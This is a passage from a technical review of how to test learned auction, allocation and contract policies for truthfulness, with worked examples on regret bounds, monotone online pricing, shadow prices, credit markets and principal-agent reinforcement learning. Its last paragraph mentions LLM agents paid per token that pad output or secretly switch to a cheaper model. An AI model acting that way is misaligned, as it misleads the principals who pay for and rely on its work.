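$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; (\sqrt P - \sqrt B)^2.$$

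The minimum regret implied by the revenue is usually tiny. RegretNet's revenue of 0.554, compared with the exact optimum of 0.549, implies a minimum of about 0.00001. One of the networks that Curry and colleagues certified earned 0.593 in the same auction, which implies a regret of at least 0.0008. Its certified regret was 0.019, more than 20 times that minimum.

Allowing a small regret can increase revenue disproportionately. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balseiro, Besbes and Castro, 2021) studies the sale of one item to one agent, where every type may have a regret of up to $\varepsilon$. If revenue changes smoothly around the best price, the seller's maximum gain from this allowance is typically proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Reducing regret by a factor of 1,000 then reduces the possible extra revenue by a factor of only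 100.

This gain requires lotteries in which the chance of winning rises gradually with the report. Each type pays slightly too much compared with the types just below it, and these overpayments add up for higher types. A small lie avoids little of the overpayment, while a large one reduces the agent's chance of winning too much. Without lotteries, the gain is only proportional to $\varepsilon$.

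The revenue test can therefore detect violations that look negligible in a search. For example, RegretNet's excess of at least 0.016 is about 16 times its measured regret. There is no comparable formula for the minimum regret with several agents, because Wang and colleagues know of no general way to make a policy with small mean regret DSIC.

### Violations that the test misses

A policy can pass this test and still reward lying. In the example with values of 1 and 2, suppose the policy charges 70% of the reported value instead of 80%. It appears to earn 2.1, which is below the limit of 2.25. But an agent with values of (2, 2) pays 2.8 if it reports honestly and 1.4 if it reports (1, 1), so it can gain 1.4 by lying.

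With three agents and two items, RegretNet's reported revenue of 1.111 passes the test because it is below the upper bound of 1.120, although its measured regret is twice as high as with two agents. The true optimal revenue could be anywhere from GemNet's 1.079 to 1.120, so a tighter bound might still reveal the violation.

A tighter bound doesn't always help. In Yao's auctions with two items and two possible values, the exact optimum is known, and Jiang and colleagues' method reproduces it to four decimal places. The lower value in these auctions is 3, and it occurs with probability 0.3.

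| Agents | Higher value | Optimum | RegretNet | Measured regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 12.740 | 12.805 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.150 | 9.174 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.477 | 7.502 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.722 | 6.680 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.831 | 7.837 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.984 | 7.998 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 4 | 7.9996 | 8.0000 | 0.036 |

RegretNet exceeds the optimum in six of the seven cases. In the seventh, where the higher value is 3.5, it earns less than the optimum and still leaves agents a regret of 0.009. It fails to collect revenue that a truthful auction would, and this shortfall hides any revenue it gains from the violations.

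The size of the excess does not reliably indicate the size of the violation. With five agents, regret is four times as high as in the first row, but the excess is only about a fifth as large. Competition among many agents lets even a truthful auction collect nearly the full value of the items, so violations can add little revenue. With eight agents, the items are worth 7.9999 on average, so RegretNet's reported revenue of 8.0000 must include some sampling error.

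Networks with a proven violation of truthfulness can also pass this test. For two agents and two items with uniform values, Curry and colleagues' networks had revenue between 0.874 and 0.882, below the bound of 0.892, even though their certified regrets were between 0.011 and 0.017. Tightening the regret budget can also lower a policy's revenue below the bound without making the policy truthful.

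### Where a bound is available

Jiang and colleagues assume that valuations are additive and that types are independent across agents. An agent's values for different items may be correlated on the grid, but lifting requires all values to be uniform.

For other distributions, they prove that the grid bound becomes valid once the tester adds a correction, which depends on the grid spacing and on how much flow passes between types. In the example with four grid points, this correction doubles the bound from 0.375 to 0.75. That total is more than the agent's average value of 0.5, and refining the grid doesn't reduce it as long as the flow moves one point at a time. A better option is to spread each flow in proportion to the density and compute the resulting virtual values exactly. This method is valid for any distribution and gives the 0.323 mentioned above.

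The published figures for a non-uniform case, a beta distribution that favours low values, omit the correction. With two agents and two items, GemNet earned 0.558 and RegretNet 0.578, and the grid bound was 0.588. This bound is proven only for the rounded values, so an auditor can't treat it as a proven limit for continuous values.

The method is also limited to small auctions. With two agents, two items and 50 points per value, computing one agent's flows requires solving 2,500 systems of 2,500 equations. A third item raises this to 125,000 systems of 125,000 equations. The largest published case has three agents and two items.

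Liu and colleagues remove this limit for values with only two possible levels by extending Yao's exact solution to any number of agents and items, as long as all values are independent and identically distributed. With two agents, three items and values of 1 or 2 with equal probability, their formula gives an optimal revenue of 4.766, compared with 4.5 from selling the items separately. A tester could train the same architecture on such an auction and compare its revenue with the exact optimum, although passing this test would not validate the deployed policy.

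If an operator needs only BIC, reported revenue should be tested against the BIC optimum. The best BIC auction may earn more than the best DSIC one, so a policy shouldn't be rejected for exceeding a DSIC bound. Liu and colleagues note that the BIC optimum is efficient to compute when the number of items is fixed. It is also a slightly looser limit for DSIC policies, since every DSIC mechanism is BIC.

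The test has no counterpart for policies that maximise welfare. VCG is truthful and achieves the highest possible welfare, so no welfare figure is too high for a truthful mechanism.

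## Checking policies that allocate over time

When tasks arrive one after another, each task a policy accepts uses capacity that a later, more valuable task may need. Owners also have more ways to misreport than in a single auction. They can misstate a task's value, duration or demand, or hold the task back until conditions improve. An owner that will return can also lie now to get better terms later. Truthfulness about a single task does not rule out holding tasks back or lying to improve later terms.

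### Why a single threshold is enough

Myerson's theorem doesn't normally cover types with several numbers, such as the value, duration and demand in Dehghan and colleagues' compute pool. Its reasoning still applies there because each owner wants one complete service and gets no value from half the processors or half the time. Once the duration and demand are fixed, the policy can only accept or reject, so it has a threshold on value, and that threshold is the critical payment.

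The policy is truthful if its threshold meets two conditions:

1. It does not depend on the reported value.
2. It never falls when the reported duration or demand rises.

An owner cannot change the price it pays by lying about value. If it overstates duration or demand, it gets the same service at the same or a higher price. If it understates either, it may pay less, but the task never finishes.

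An earlier example broke the second condition because claiming a longer duration lowered the price from 4.8 to 4. Stein and colleagues' 2020 linear policy avoids this by correcting the signs of its coefficients after every training step. Mishra and Moustafa's 2023 neural policy lacks this protection. According to Dehghan and colleagues, it encourages monotonicity only on reports seen in training, and its price is a statistic of past reports instead of the threshold.

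### What a linear rule cannot learn

A linear rule adds up its inputs, so a busy resource shifts the score of every task by the same amount. Dehghan and colleagues construct a case where such a rule fails. It has two types of valuable task: type A needs both resources 1 and 2, and type B needs both 3 and 4. It also has two types of low-value task: type C needs only resource 1, and type D needs only resource 4.

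If resource 2 is busy, no A task can run, so the policy should let a C task use resource 1. If resource 2 is free, the policy should often keep resource 1 for an A task. The same reasoning applies to D tasks, with B in place of A and resource 3 in place of resource 2. The policy should therefore accept C and reject D when 2 is busy and 3 is free, and do the reverse when 2 is free and 3 is busy. This requires a busy resource 2 to raise the score for C more than a busy resource 3 does, and the opposite for D, so no single pair of weights works for both.

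Their network can represent both cases. Its linear units have positive weights on value, negative weights on duration and demand, and unrestricted weights on time and busy resources. The network combines the units in each group with a smooth maximum, $\log(e^a + e^b + \dots)$, and then combines the groups with a smooth minimum. Both operations preserve the direction in which each report moves the score, so the score is monotone in each report whatever weights training produces.

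### One critical payment, step by step

Suppose a small network of this kind accepts a task with value $v$ (at most 24) and duration $\ell$ when

$$\log\!\left(e^{\,v/6-3} + e^{\,v/24-\ell/6}\right) \ge 0.$$

An owner has a task worth 16 that takes 6 slots. With a linear score we could find the threshold by division, but here the policy has to use binary search, fixing the duration at 6 and repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

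| Value tried | Score | Decision | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.026 | reject | 12 and 24 |
| 18 | 0.576 | accept | 12 and 18 |
| 15 | 0.258 | accept | 12 and 15 |
| 13.5 | 0.112 | accept | 12 and 13.5 |
| 12.75 | 0.042 | accept | 12 and 12.75 |

After 25 steps the range is narrower than a millionth, and the price is about 12.29. An honest owner gains 3.71. If the owner claims 9 slots, the price is 14.80 and it gains 1.20. If it claims 5 slots, it pays 11.02 and its task never finishes.

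Rounding errors could flip a decision close to the threshold. Dehghan and colleagues therefore compute each score as an interval guaranteed to contain the exact result. If the interval includes zero, the program repeats the calculation with more digits, and it returns an error if the sign remains unclear. The program bases the price on the upper end of the final interval.

That still leaves a tiny incentive to lie. Suppose the search tolerance is 0.01, exaggerated for illustration, and a task's exact threshold is 5.000 for 2 slots and 5.004 for 3. Two separate searches might return 5.010 and 5.004, so the owner of the 2-slot task could save 0.006 by claiming it needs 3. The remedy is to add one tolerance for every extra slot or unit of demand. The prices become 5.030 and 5.034, so the longer task has the higher price. The published experiments omitted this correction. The possible gain is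 negligible at their tolerance of one millionth, but an auditor should check that the deployed code includes the correction.

### Training and welfare

Dehghan and colleagues trained the network in two ways. In reinforcement learning, it learned from 8,000 simulated episodes to estimate the total value that would follow from accepting or rejecting a task. In imitation learning, it copied the decisions of a teacher, such as a hand-written rule or a planner that samples possible future arrivals. The teacher doesn't have to be truthful, because the guarantee of truthfulness comes from the network's structure and the payment.

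The table gives welfare as a percentage of the best a planner with full knowledge of the future could achieve, or of an upper bound on it. The imitation column shows the best of five variants. The posted price is a fixed charge per unit of resource and slot. It was tuned on the same episodes used to score it, which inflates its score.

| Tasks | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Linear rule | First come, first served | Posted price |
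|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four resources (A to D above) | 97.8 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| One resource, 20 slots | 94.2 | 100 | 99.2 | 41.7 | 62.5 |
| One resource, 100 slots | 91.2 | 96.0 | 88.8 | 55.9 | 76.4 |
| Two resources, mixed demands | 81.2 | 84.8 | 79.2 | 77.0 | 82.1 |
| Two resources, joint and single demands | 95.3 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 74.1 | 95.4 |

The network's advantage is clearest on the tasks designed to defeat a linear rule. The reinforcement-learning version of the network does worse than the linear rule in two of the other four cases. The posted price also meets both conditions for truthfulness and slightly beats the reinforcement-learning version in the last two rows. An operator should therefore try the simple rules first.

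Imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning in almost every case and was much faster. For the four-resource tasks, copying the hand-written rule took 261 seconds, compared with about six and a half hours for reinforcement learning. The 261 seconds exclude the time spent finding the rule. The rule by itself scored 97.3% on the episodes used to tune it.

A search for profitable lies found none in any of the fully monotone networks, during or after training. A control network that was monotone only in value had profitable lies in 29% of the examined states at its worst checkpoint, so testing false values alone is not enough. The search combined each false value with a false duration or a false demand for one resource, but not both. For the monotone networks, the proof covers lies about both, and the search only tests the code.

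### Waiting and splitting

The proof assumes that the provider observes when a task arrives. This is reasonable for an electric car that is already plugged in, but the owner of a training run can delay submitting it. If the policy would reject a C task because resource 2 is free, the owner can wait to submit it until an A task has started and the threshold is lower. Dehghan and colleagues leave such delays to future work.

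Both conditions also depend on a task being worthless if its owner understates its length. Many computing jobs save their progress, so an owner can buy too little time and resubmit the rest later. Suppose a policy charges 2 for a task of 6 slots and 6 for one of 12. This satisfies both conditions, but an owner that splits a 12-slot job into two 6-slot tasks pays only 4, provided the policy accepts both at that price.

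### Agents that come back

The proof also assumes that each owner submits only one task. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies agents that compete for a resource in every round, while the operator must keep total energy use or spending within a budget.

The standard approach is a *primal-dual* method, which keeps a *shadow price* for each constraint. The price rises when recent consumption exceeds the budgeted rate and falls when consumption is below it. In each round, the method gives the resource to the agent whose reported value most exceeds the shadow cost of serving that agent. Agents can exploit this because their reports in one round affect the shadow price in later rounds.

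For example, suppose a single agent uses one unit of energy whenever it gets the resource, and pays the shadow price. The budget allows half a unit per round, and after each round the price changes by 0.2 times the difference between actual and budgeted use. The price starts at 0.5, and the agent values the resource at 0.6 in the first round and 0.9 in the second.

| First report | Gain in round 1 | Price in round 2 | Gain in round 2 | Total gain |
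|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Within a single round, the agent has no reason to misreport, because its report cannot change the price it faces in that round. But it gains 0.1 overall by pretending not to need the resource, which then sits idle for a round. Testing each round separately would miss this incentive to misreport.

Dai and colleagues also had agents learn how to report through reinforcement learning, over 1,000 trials of a game with 1,000 rounds. Under the standard method, the agents learned to misreport, and the resource often went to the wrong agent. Under the corrected mechanism, they learned to report almost truthfully, and welfare was higher.

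The correction has three parts. A payment based on VCG, adjusted for shadow prices, removes the gain from lying within a round. Shadow prices stay frozen for a whole block of rounds, so a lie can benefit the agent only after the block ends. In the example, with the price frozen at 0.5, the honest agent would get 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and skipping the first round would reduce that by 0.1. Finally, randomly chosen exploration rounds make an agent lose by lying. Without them, many lies would change nothing in the current round, so an agent could use them to influence the next block without losing anything. For instance, if the operator offers the resource at a random price between 0 and 1, an agent that misstates its value by 0.1 loses 0.005 on average.

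Slower price updates also make the mechanism learn more slowly. In the basic version, the total welfare lost compared with the best allocation in hindsight grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. (This literature also calls that loss "regret", but it is unrelated to misreporting.) A second version predicts how much the agents will consume at each possible shadow price, which reduces the loss to about $\sqrt T$. When the distributions are unknown, no method can achieve a fundamentally slower rate of growth, even with honest agents. If each round is worth at most 1, the two losses over a million rounds are about 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the basic version, each agent misreports by at most about 0.01 in all but roughly 10,000 of those rounds.

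This guarantee is weaker than DSIC because near-honest reporting is best only if the other agents also follow their equilibrium strategies. It also relies on agents caring less about the future than about the present. In the two-round example, skipping the first round helps an agent only if it values the second more than half as much as the first. A company that plans its computing needs a year ahead may be much more patient than the proof assumes.

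### Allocation without payments

A university or relief organisation may be unable to charge at all. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, study a planner that visits agents in turn and gives each a share of a limited stock, knowing only what the agents say they need. An agent that needs $d$ and receives $x$ has utility

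$$\min(x, d) - \alpha\max(x-d,\,0),$$

so receiving too much is a burden, and $\alpha$ measures how heavy it is.

They prove that a deterministic rule is truthful exactly when it amounts to giving each agent the quantity it likes best from a menu, which may depend on the remaining stock. The simplest such rule is a *cap*, which gives everyone what they ask for up to a limit.

This leads to an easy test. Wherever the allocation rises gradually with the request, it must equal the request. A policy that grants 80% of every request fails, because an agent that needs 0.4 will ask for 0.5. Where the allocation jumps from a lower amount $a$ to a higher amount $b$, the jump must come at a need of

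$$\frac{a+\alpha b}{1+\alpha}.$$

If a policy gives out either 0.2 or 0.6, and $\alpha = 1$, it must switch from 0.2 to 0.6 at a reported need of 0.4. If it switches at 0.3, an agent that needs 0.35 and reports it truthfully receives 0.6, which is worth 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 to it. The agent would do better to claim less and receive 0.2.

A tester should not reject a policy just because its allocations jump over some quantities, since such a policy can be fairer than the best cap. In one example with two agents, a stock of 0.45 and $\alpha = 10$ for the first agent, the best cap is about 0.169 and achieves a fairness score of about 0.35. A menu with every quantity up to 0.071, plus exactly 0.176, achieves 0.37. The score is based on the share of each agent's need that the planner meets, and gives weight to the worse-served agent.

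An allocation rule can perform much worse if its design ignores misreports. Salamat and colleagues simulated 1,440 scenarios with three agents each. They found the best rule for honest agents, then let the agents respond to it strategically. The score fell by an average of 36.4 percentage points when the stock covered 40% of expected need, and by 34.0 points when it covered 60%. The loss was smaller when the stock was very scarce, because the rule then gave little to anyone, and when it was plentiful, because agents got what they needed anyway. Averaged over all stock levels, switching to the best truthful rule recovered about 8 to 12 points in the settings they list.

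The menus work only if agents don't want more than they need. A team that can stockpile data or lend out spare processors will always pick the largest quantity on the menu. Without payments, the only truthful rule is then to give the team a fixed amount, whatever it reports.

### Credits instead of money

Companies can also hand out an internal currency. In *Quota Marketplace*, Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) describe the system Google uses to allocate several hundred thousand chips for training machine-learning models. Teams receive a steady income of credits, and an automated bidder bids them for the chips their jobs need. About once a minute, the system sets a price for each type of chip at which demand matches supply. On average, 93% of the chips were in use, compared with 75% in a conventional pool of similar size. This comparison does not measure whether teams report honestly.

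One reason for using prices is that earlier schemes, which give each team a budget of chip-hours, encourage teams to hide demand. For example, two teams might share two chips for two rounds under a scheme that gives priority to whichever team has used less. Team 1 values each chip at 0.4 in the first round and 1 in the second, while team 2 needs chips only in the second round, when it also values each at 1. If team 1 honestly asks for both chips in the first round, it gains 0.8 but loses both second-round chips to team 2. If it instead claims to need none in the first round, both chips sit idle in that round, but team 1 gets one chip in the second and gains 1.

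Sivan and colleagues prove that their market avoids such waste, assuming that no team is large enough to affect prices and that teams can predict future prices. The proof establishes efficiency but assumes the behaviour that a truthfulness check is meant to test. A large team can gain by understating its demand. Suppose there are 100 chips, one team needs 60 of them, and the others will spend 60 credits however many chips that buys. The price is 1.5 credits per chip, and the large team pays 90 credits. If it asks for only 50 chips, the price falls to 1.2 and it pays 60. It saves 3 credits for each chip it gives up, twice the original market price. A team that needs only 6 of the 100 chips at the same starting price saves about 1.58 credits by giving one up, close to the market price, so it has little reason to lie.

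The system also limits short bursts of bidding. A team can bid only as much as it could keep paying for 120 minutes, so a team with 1,200 credits and no new income can spend at most 10 credits per minute. Sivan and colleagues introduced this rule to stabilise prices and prevent abuse, but it doesn't stop a large team from understating its demand.

Charging credits deters lying only if the team can use the credits it saves. If unspent credits expire at the end of the month, a team loses nothing by overpaying on the last day, so even a critical payment gives it no reason to be honest then.

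### VCG payments in every round

A market that clears every few seconds or minutes could also charge VCG payments in each round. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* tests this for AI agents that buy services, such as image analysis, that depend on shared machines. VCG payments require an exactly optimal allocation, and how the services share machines determines whether a fast greedy procedure finds it.

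Suppose machines 1 and 2 can each run one task. A task for service X needs machine 1 and is worth 5, a task for service Z needs machine 2 and is worth 4, and a task for service Y is worth 6. If Y needs only machine 1, the greedy procedure accepts Y and then Z for a total of 10, which is optimal. If Y needs both machines, the procedure accepts only Y, although X and Z together are worth 9. As in the earlier two-machine example, the owner of the X task can then gain by bidding high enough that the procedure accepts X first.

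In the second case, the sets of services that depend on each machine overlap, but neither contains the other. The paper calls this a *crossing*. In its simulations, the greedy allocation was always optimal without crossings, but a single crossing made it suboptimal in 14.7% of rounds with high load. Truthfulness failed where the allocation was suboptimal, as in the test with 90 agents described earlier.

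One remedy is to reserve part of each shared machine for particular services, which removes the crossing. In the example, reserving machine 1 for X and machine 2 for Z guarantees the total of 9 but would shut out a Y task worth 12. In the simulations, reservations made the allocation optimal again within the reserved capacity, but the market admitted fewer tasks.

Even with an optimal allocation, the guarantee covers only one round and one agent at a time, so it doesn't stop agents from colluding or from lying now to gain later. It also applies only to VCG payments, whereas the paper's main experiments adjust prices until demand fits capacity. The paper acknowledges that this method is not truthful, so an operator that deploys it can't rely on the VCG results.

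### Checks to add for sequential policies

The following checks supplement the ones for a single decision:

1. *Sweep every part of the report.* Save states from many points in a simulation, including some that follow dishonest reports. In each state, vary value, duration and demand, separately and together. The price must not depend on value, and it must never fall when duration or demand rises.
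2. *Delay the task.* Replay the same stream of arrivals and submit the task in every later slot that still meets its deadline. Report both the largest gain in hindsight and the average gain from a fixed waiting rule, since an owner doesn't know what will arrive.
3. *Split and merge tasks.* Compare the price of a long job with the total price of shorter jobs that do the same work, and ask owners what a partly finished job is worth to them.
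4. *Give one owner several tasks.* Add up its utility over the whole run, and train an agent to maximise that total. If the agent beats honest reporting, the policy has failed. If it doesn't, a better-trained or more patient agent still might.
5. *Leave updates switched on.* If the deployed policy retrains or adjusts prices using past reports, the test has to do the same, because returning agents exploit these updates. Repeat the test with longer intervals between updates.
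6. *Without payments, list the possible allocations.* For each level of remaining stock, record every quantity that some report can obtain, and check that each agent receives the one it prefers.
7. *With credits, test the largest buyers.* Reduce the reported demand of each large team by 10% and 20%, and compare the credits it saves with the value of the chips it gives up. Check whether credits expire.
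8. *With VCG payments, test the busiest rounds.* Compare the allocation with that of an exact solver. An average over all rounds can hide failures that occur only under high load.

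## Checking learned rewards for effort

When a policy pays agents for work the operator cannot observe, the tester compares the agents' possible actions instead of their reports, as in the earlier flat-fee example.

### Contracts and the incentive constraint

In the standard model, a *principal* (here the operator's policy) hires an agent. The agent chooses an action $a$ at a cost $c(a)$, which the principal cannot see. The action leads to an *outcome* $o$ with probability $q_a(o)$, and both sides see the outcome. A *contract* is a list of payments $b(o)$, one for each outcome. *Limited liability* requires every payment to be zero or more, so the agent never has to pay the principal. A contract induces action $a$ if it satisfies the *incentive constraint*

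$$\sum_o q_a(o)\,b(o) - c(a) \;\ge\; \sum_o q_{a'}(o)\,b(o) - c(a') \quad\text{for every other action } a'.$$

Individual rationality then follows from limited liability if the agent has an action that costs nothing, as Dütting and colleagues explain in their introduction to contract theory.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that is easiest to follow as a single round. Effort costs the agent 0.8 and leads to a good outcome with probability 0.9. Idleness costs nothing and leads to one with probability 0.1. A good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.556, to the principal, and a bad one is worth nothing.

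If the principal pays $b$ for a good outcome, the agent's expected payoff is $0.9b - 0.8$ if it works and $0.1b$ if it doesn't. The agent therefore works if $b$ is at least 1, assuming it works when indifferent. At $b = 1$, the principal keeps $0.9 \times (14/9 - 1) = 0.5$ on average.

If the principal could see the agent's effort, it would pay 0.8 for that effort and keep 0.6. When effort is hidden, the principal keeps 0.1 less. That 0.1 goes to the agent, because an idle agent would also collect the payment one time in ten. To keep the full 0.6, the principal would have to pay 0.9 for a good outcome and fine the agent 0.1 for a bad one, but limited liability forbids the fine.

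### A small error in the payment

A trained policy will rarely hit the threshold of 1 exactly. The table shows what happens near it.

| Payment for a good outcome | Agent's gain from effort | Agent's gain from idleness | Agent's choice | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.800 | 0 | idleness | 0.156 |
| 0.98 | 0.082 | 0.098 | idleness | 0.058 |
| 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | effort | 0.500 |
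| 1.05 | 0.145 | 0.105 | effort | 0.455 |

Paying 2% too little costs the principal 88% of its profit and leaves it worse off than paying nothing, while paying 5% too much costs it only 9%. When the payment is 2% too low, the agent gains just 0.016 by idling, so a tester who looked only at the agent's gain would miss how serious the failure is.

A margin protects against this. Suppose training error shifts the payment by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every shift equally likely. A principal that aims for 1 underpays half the time and keeps 0.268 on average. If it aims for 1.05, it never underpays and keeps 0.455.

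### Why Myerson's theorem does not settle the matter

An auction can enforce its allocation by handing over the item, but Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen point out in *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021) that a contract can only recommend an action, which the agent may ignore.

Some actions are impossible to induce, whatever the payments. Suppose the agent can also make half an effort, which costs 0.5 and produces a good outcome half the time. Tossing a coin between full effort and idleness produces good outcomes equally often, at an average cost of 0.4. Under any payments, the agent therefore gains 0.1 more on average from the coin toss than from half an effort, so full effort or idleness must be better for it than half an effort. Hermalin and Katz showed in 1991 that payments can induce an action exactly when no mix of the other actions produces the same outcome probabilities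 at a lower average cost. A tester can check this condition before looking at the payments, much as the monotonicity test comes before the payment test in an auction.

Alon and colleagues study agents that also have a private cost per unit of effort. A policy might recommend full effort to agents with low costs, half effort to those with medium costs, and no effort to the rest. This rule is monotone, which would be enough in Myerson's setting, but here no payments can make the middle group follow it. Their condition covers mixtures of types and actions together, and a program can check it efficiently. Myerson's payment formula still applies to rules that satisfy it.

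If agents report their costs before working, the tester has to try each false report with each action, because testing false reports and idling separately can miss a profitable combination of the two. Suppose a good outcome has probability 0.9 if the agent works and 0.1 if it idles. The policy pays 1 for a good outcome if the agent reports a cost of 0.8, and offers no work to agents that report more than 1. An agent with a true cost of 1.2 gets nothing if it reports honestly. If it reports 0.8, it loses 0.3 on average by working but gains 0.1 on average by idling.

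*Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) finds a case where the search is simpler. Several agents compete for a task, each with a private cost $c$ and success probability $q$, and the winner receives a payment $b$ only if it succeeds. An agent that works and wins the task with probability $x$ expects

$$x(qb - c) = q \cdot x\,(b - c/q).$$

The factor $q$ scales the agent's payoff from every option equally, so only the ratio $c/q$ affects which report is best for the agent. The tester can therefore vary this ratio instead of varying $c$ and $q$ separately.

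### When paying more is also a mistake

With more than two outcomes, a higher payment isn't always safer. In an example by Dütting and colleagues, an idle agent produces nothing of value. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and produces a result worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and produces the result worth 7 with probability 5/6 and the result worth 1 otherwise. The best contract pays 3 for the result worth 7 and nothing for the others. The table compares this contract with *linear* contracts, which give the agent a fixed share of the result's value.

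| Contract | Agent's choice | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for the top result | high effort | 3.50 |
| 3 for the top result, 0.1 for the lower one | moderate effort | 2.45 |
| 50% share | high effort | 3.00 |
| 51% share | high effort | 2.94 |
| 49% share | moderate effort | 2.04 |

The extra 0.1 is harmful because moderate effort produces the lower result more often. Under a linear contract, a slightly higher share costs the principal only slightly more, so the designer knows to err toward a higher share.

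Linear contracts also work better when the agent can take actions that the designer did not foresee. For example, the agent might find a trick that takes no effort and produces the top result one time in five and nothing otherwise. Under the first contract, the agent earns 0.6 from the trick and 0.5 from high effort, so it uses the trick and the principal keeps 0.8 instead of 3.5. With a 50% share, the agent earns 0.7 from the trick and 1 from high effort, so it chooses high effort. Carroll proved in 2015 that when the principal knows only some of the agent's actions, a linear contract gives the best worst-case guarantee.

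### Learning contracts for several rounds

Ivanov and colleagues extend the model to a sequence of decisions in which each outcome also determines the next state. In each state, the principal's policy offers a contract, and the agent's policy chooses an action after seeing it. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the principal's policy fixed and find the agent's best response to every contract it might see in every state.
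2. Hold those responses fixed and find the principal's best policy.

In a game with a horizon of $T$ steps, this procedure reaches a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, where both sides do the best they can from every state onwards, including states they rarely reach, after at most $T+1$ iterations. The proof works backwards from the last decision. Nothing follows that decision, so the first iteration gets it right, the next iteration gets the decision before it right, and so on. If the game has no final step, the procedure may never converge.

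Subgame perfection rules out threats that the principal would not want to carry out. If the example with effort and idleness lasts two rounds, the equilibrium pays 1 for a good outcome in each round, and the principal keeps 1 in total. If the principal could commit in advance to pay nothing in the second round after a bad first outcome, the agent would work in the first round for a payment of 0.9 for a good outcome, and the principal would keep about 1.06. (The paper's figure of 1.04 leaves out the good outcomes that idle agents produce.) But once the first outcome is bad, carrying out the threat hurts both the principal and an agent that worked hard but was unlucky.

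For larger problems, Ivanov and colleagues use deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the long-term value of each action. The agent's network leaves out the immediate payment, so a program can predict the agent's response to any contract by adding that contract's expected payment for each action. The principal's network estimates the value of inducing each action. A linear program then finds the contract that satisfies the incentive constraints with the lowest expected payment.

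The test used three randomly generated decision trees with 1,023 states each. Against an agent that always responded optimally, the principal earned about 2% less than in equilibrium, although it recommended the right action in only about 90% of states. The wrong recommendations were probably in states that rarely arose or mattered little.

*Nudging* adds the margin from the single-round example to the linear program. If the agent's estimated values may be wrong by up to $E$, the recommended action must beat every other action by $2E$, which is 0.04 when $E = 0.02$. Effort raises the probability of a good outcome by 0.8, so the payment has to rise by 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, to 1.05. If effort raised that probability by only 0.1, the same margin would add 0.4 to the payment. The published bound on the cost of nudging assumes that each recommended action makes some outcome more likely than any other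 action does. Half effort in the earlier example does not meet this condition, and no margin can make the agent choose it.

*Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same model but studies how much a principal loses while learning how its agent and the environment behave. If the principal knows the agent's costs, its total loss over $T$ episodes grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. If it doesn't, the loss grows as $T^{2/3}$ in the case of a single decision per episode. The principal in this model sees the agent's action after paying, so it has more to learn from than a principal that never finds out how hard the agent worked.

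### The Coin Game

*Reward shaping*, the usual way to make learning agents cooperate, changes the rewards they train on. This works if one organisation trains all the agents and can set their rewards. An operator that deals with other owners' agents has to pay to change their incentives.

Ivanov and colleagues measured this cost in the Coin Game. A red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps, and each gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Total welfare is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish agents collect both colours. The principal recommends moves, pays agents for following them, and can see every move. The experiment therefore tests learned payments and long-term incentives but not hidden effort.

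Making cooperation an equilibrium doesn't guarantee it, because agents may settle on a different equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other agent gets nothing. Paying each agent 1 when both cooperate makes cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one as well. If the principal also promises 2 to a lone cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other agent does, and the principal doesn't have to pay the 2 when both cooperate.

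The Coin Game policy is meant to make payments of this stronger kind. Exact payments would depend on everything the other agent might do later, so training covers only two cases, one where an agent always follows the recommendations and one where it always ignores them.

After training, Ivanov and colleagues froze the principal's policy and trained new agents against it, without giving the principal access to their networks. Welfare stayed close to the optimum, and payments were just over 30% of welfare. The new agents followed the principal's recommendations in 80% to 90% of states and earned about as much as they would have by always following them. Spending the same budget on a fixed share of each agent's rewards produced much lower welfare.

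A smaller version, with a 3 × 3 grid and 20 steps, gave worse results. The policy looked nearly optimal during training, and only the test with new agents revealed a problem. Welfare fell short of the optimum and was no higher than with the fixed share. An agent could earn 5% to 10% more by deviating from the recommendations if the other agent deviated too, but gained nothing if the other agent followed them. Following the recommendations was therefore close to an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. Increasing the payments by 10% of welfare removed the gain from deviating and brought welfare back to the optimum.

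### Agents with unknown costs, models and beliefs

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, describe how charging by the token rewards agents for being verbose or for secretly using a cheaper model. They propose paying the agent a share $\alpha$ of the value of its accuracy. The agent chooses a model and a token budget that the principal doesn't see. If a model's maximum accuracy is $M$ and the agent spends tokens on it only when $\alpha$ exceeds $\tau$, the agent chooses a budget that yields an accuracy of $M(1-\tau/\alpha)$.

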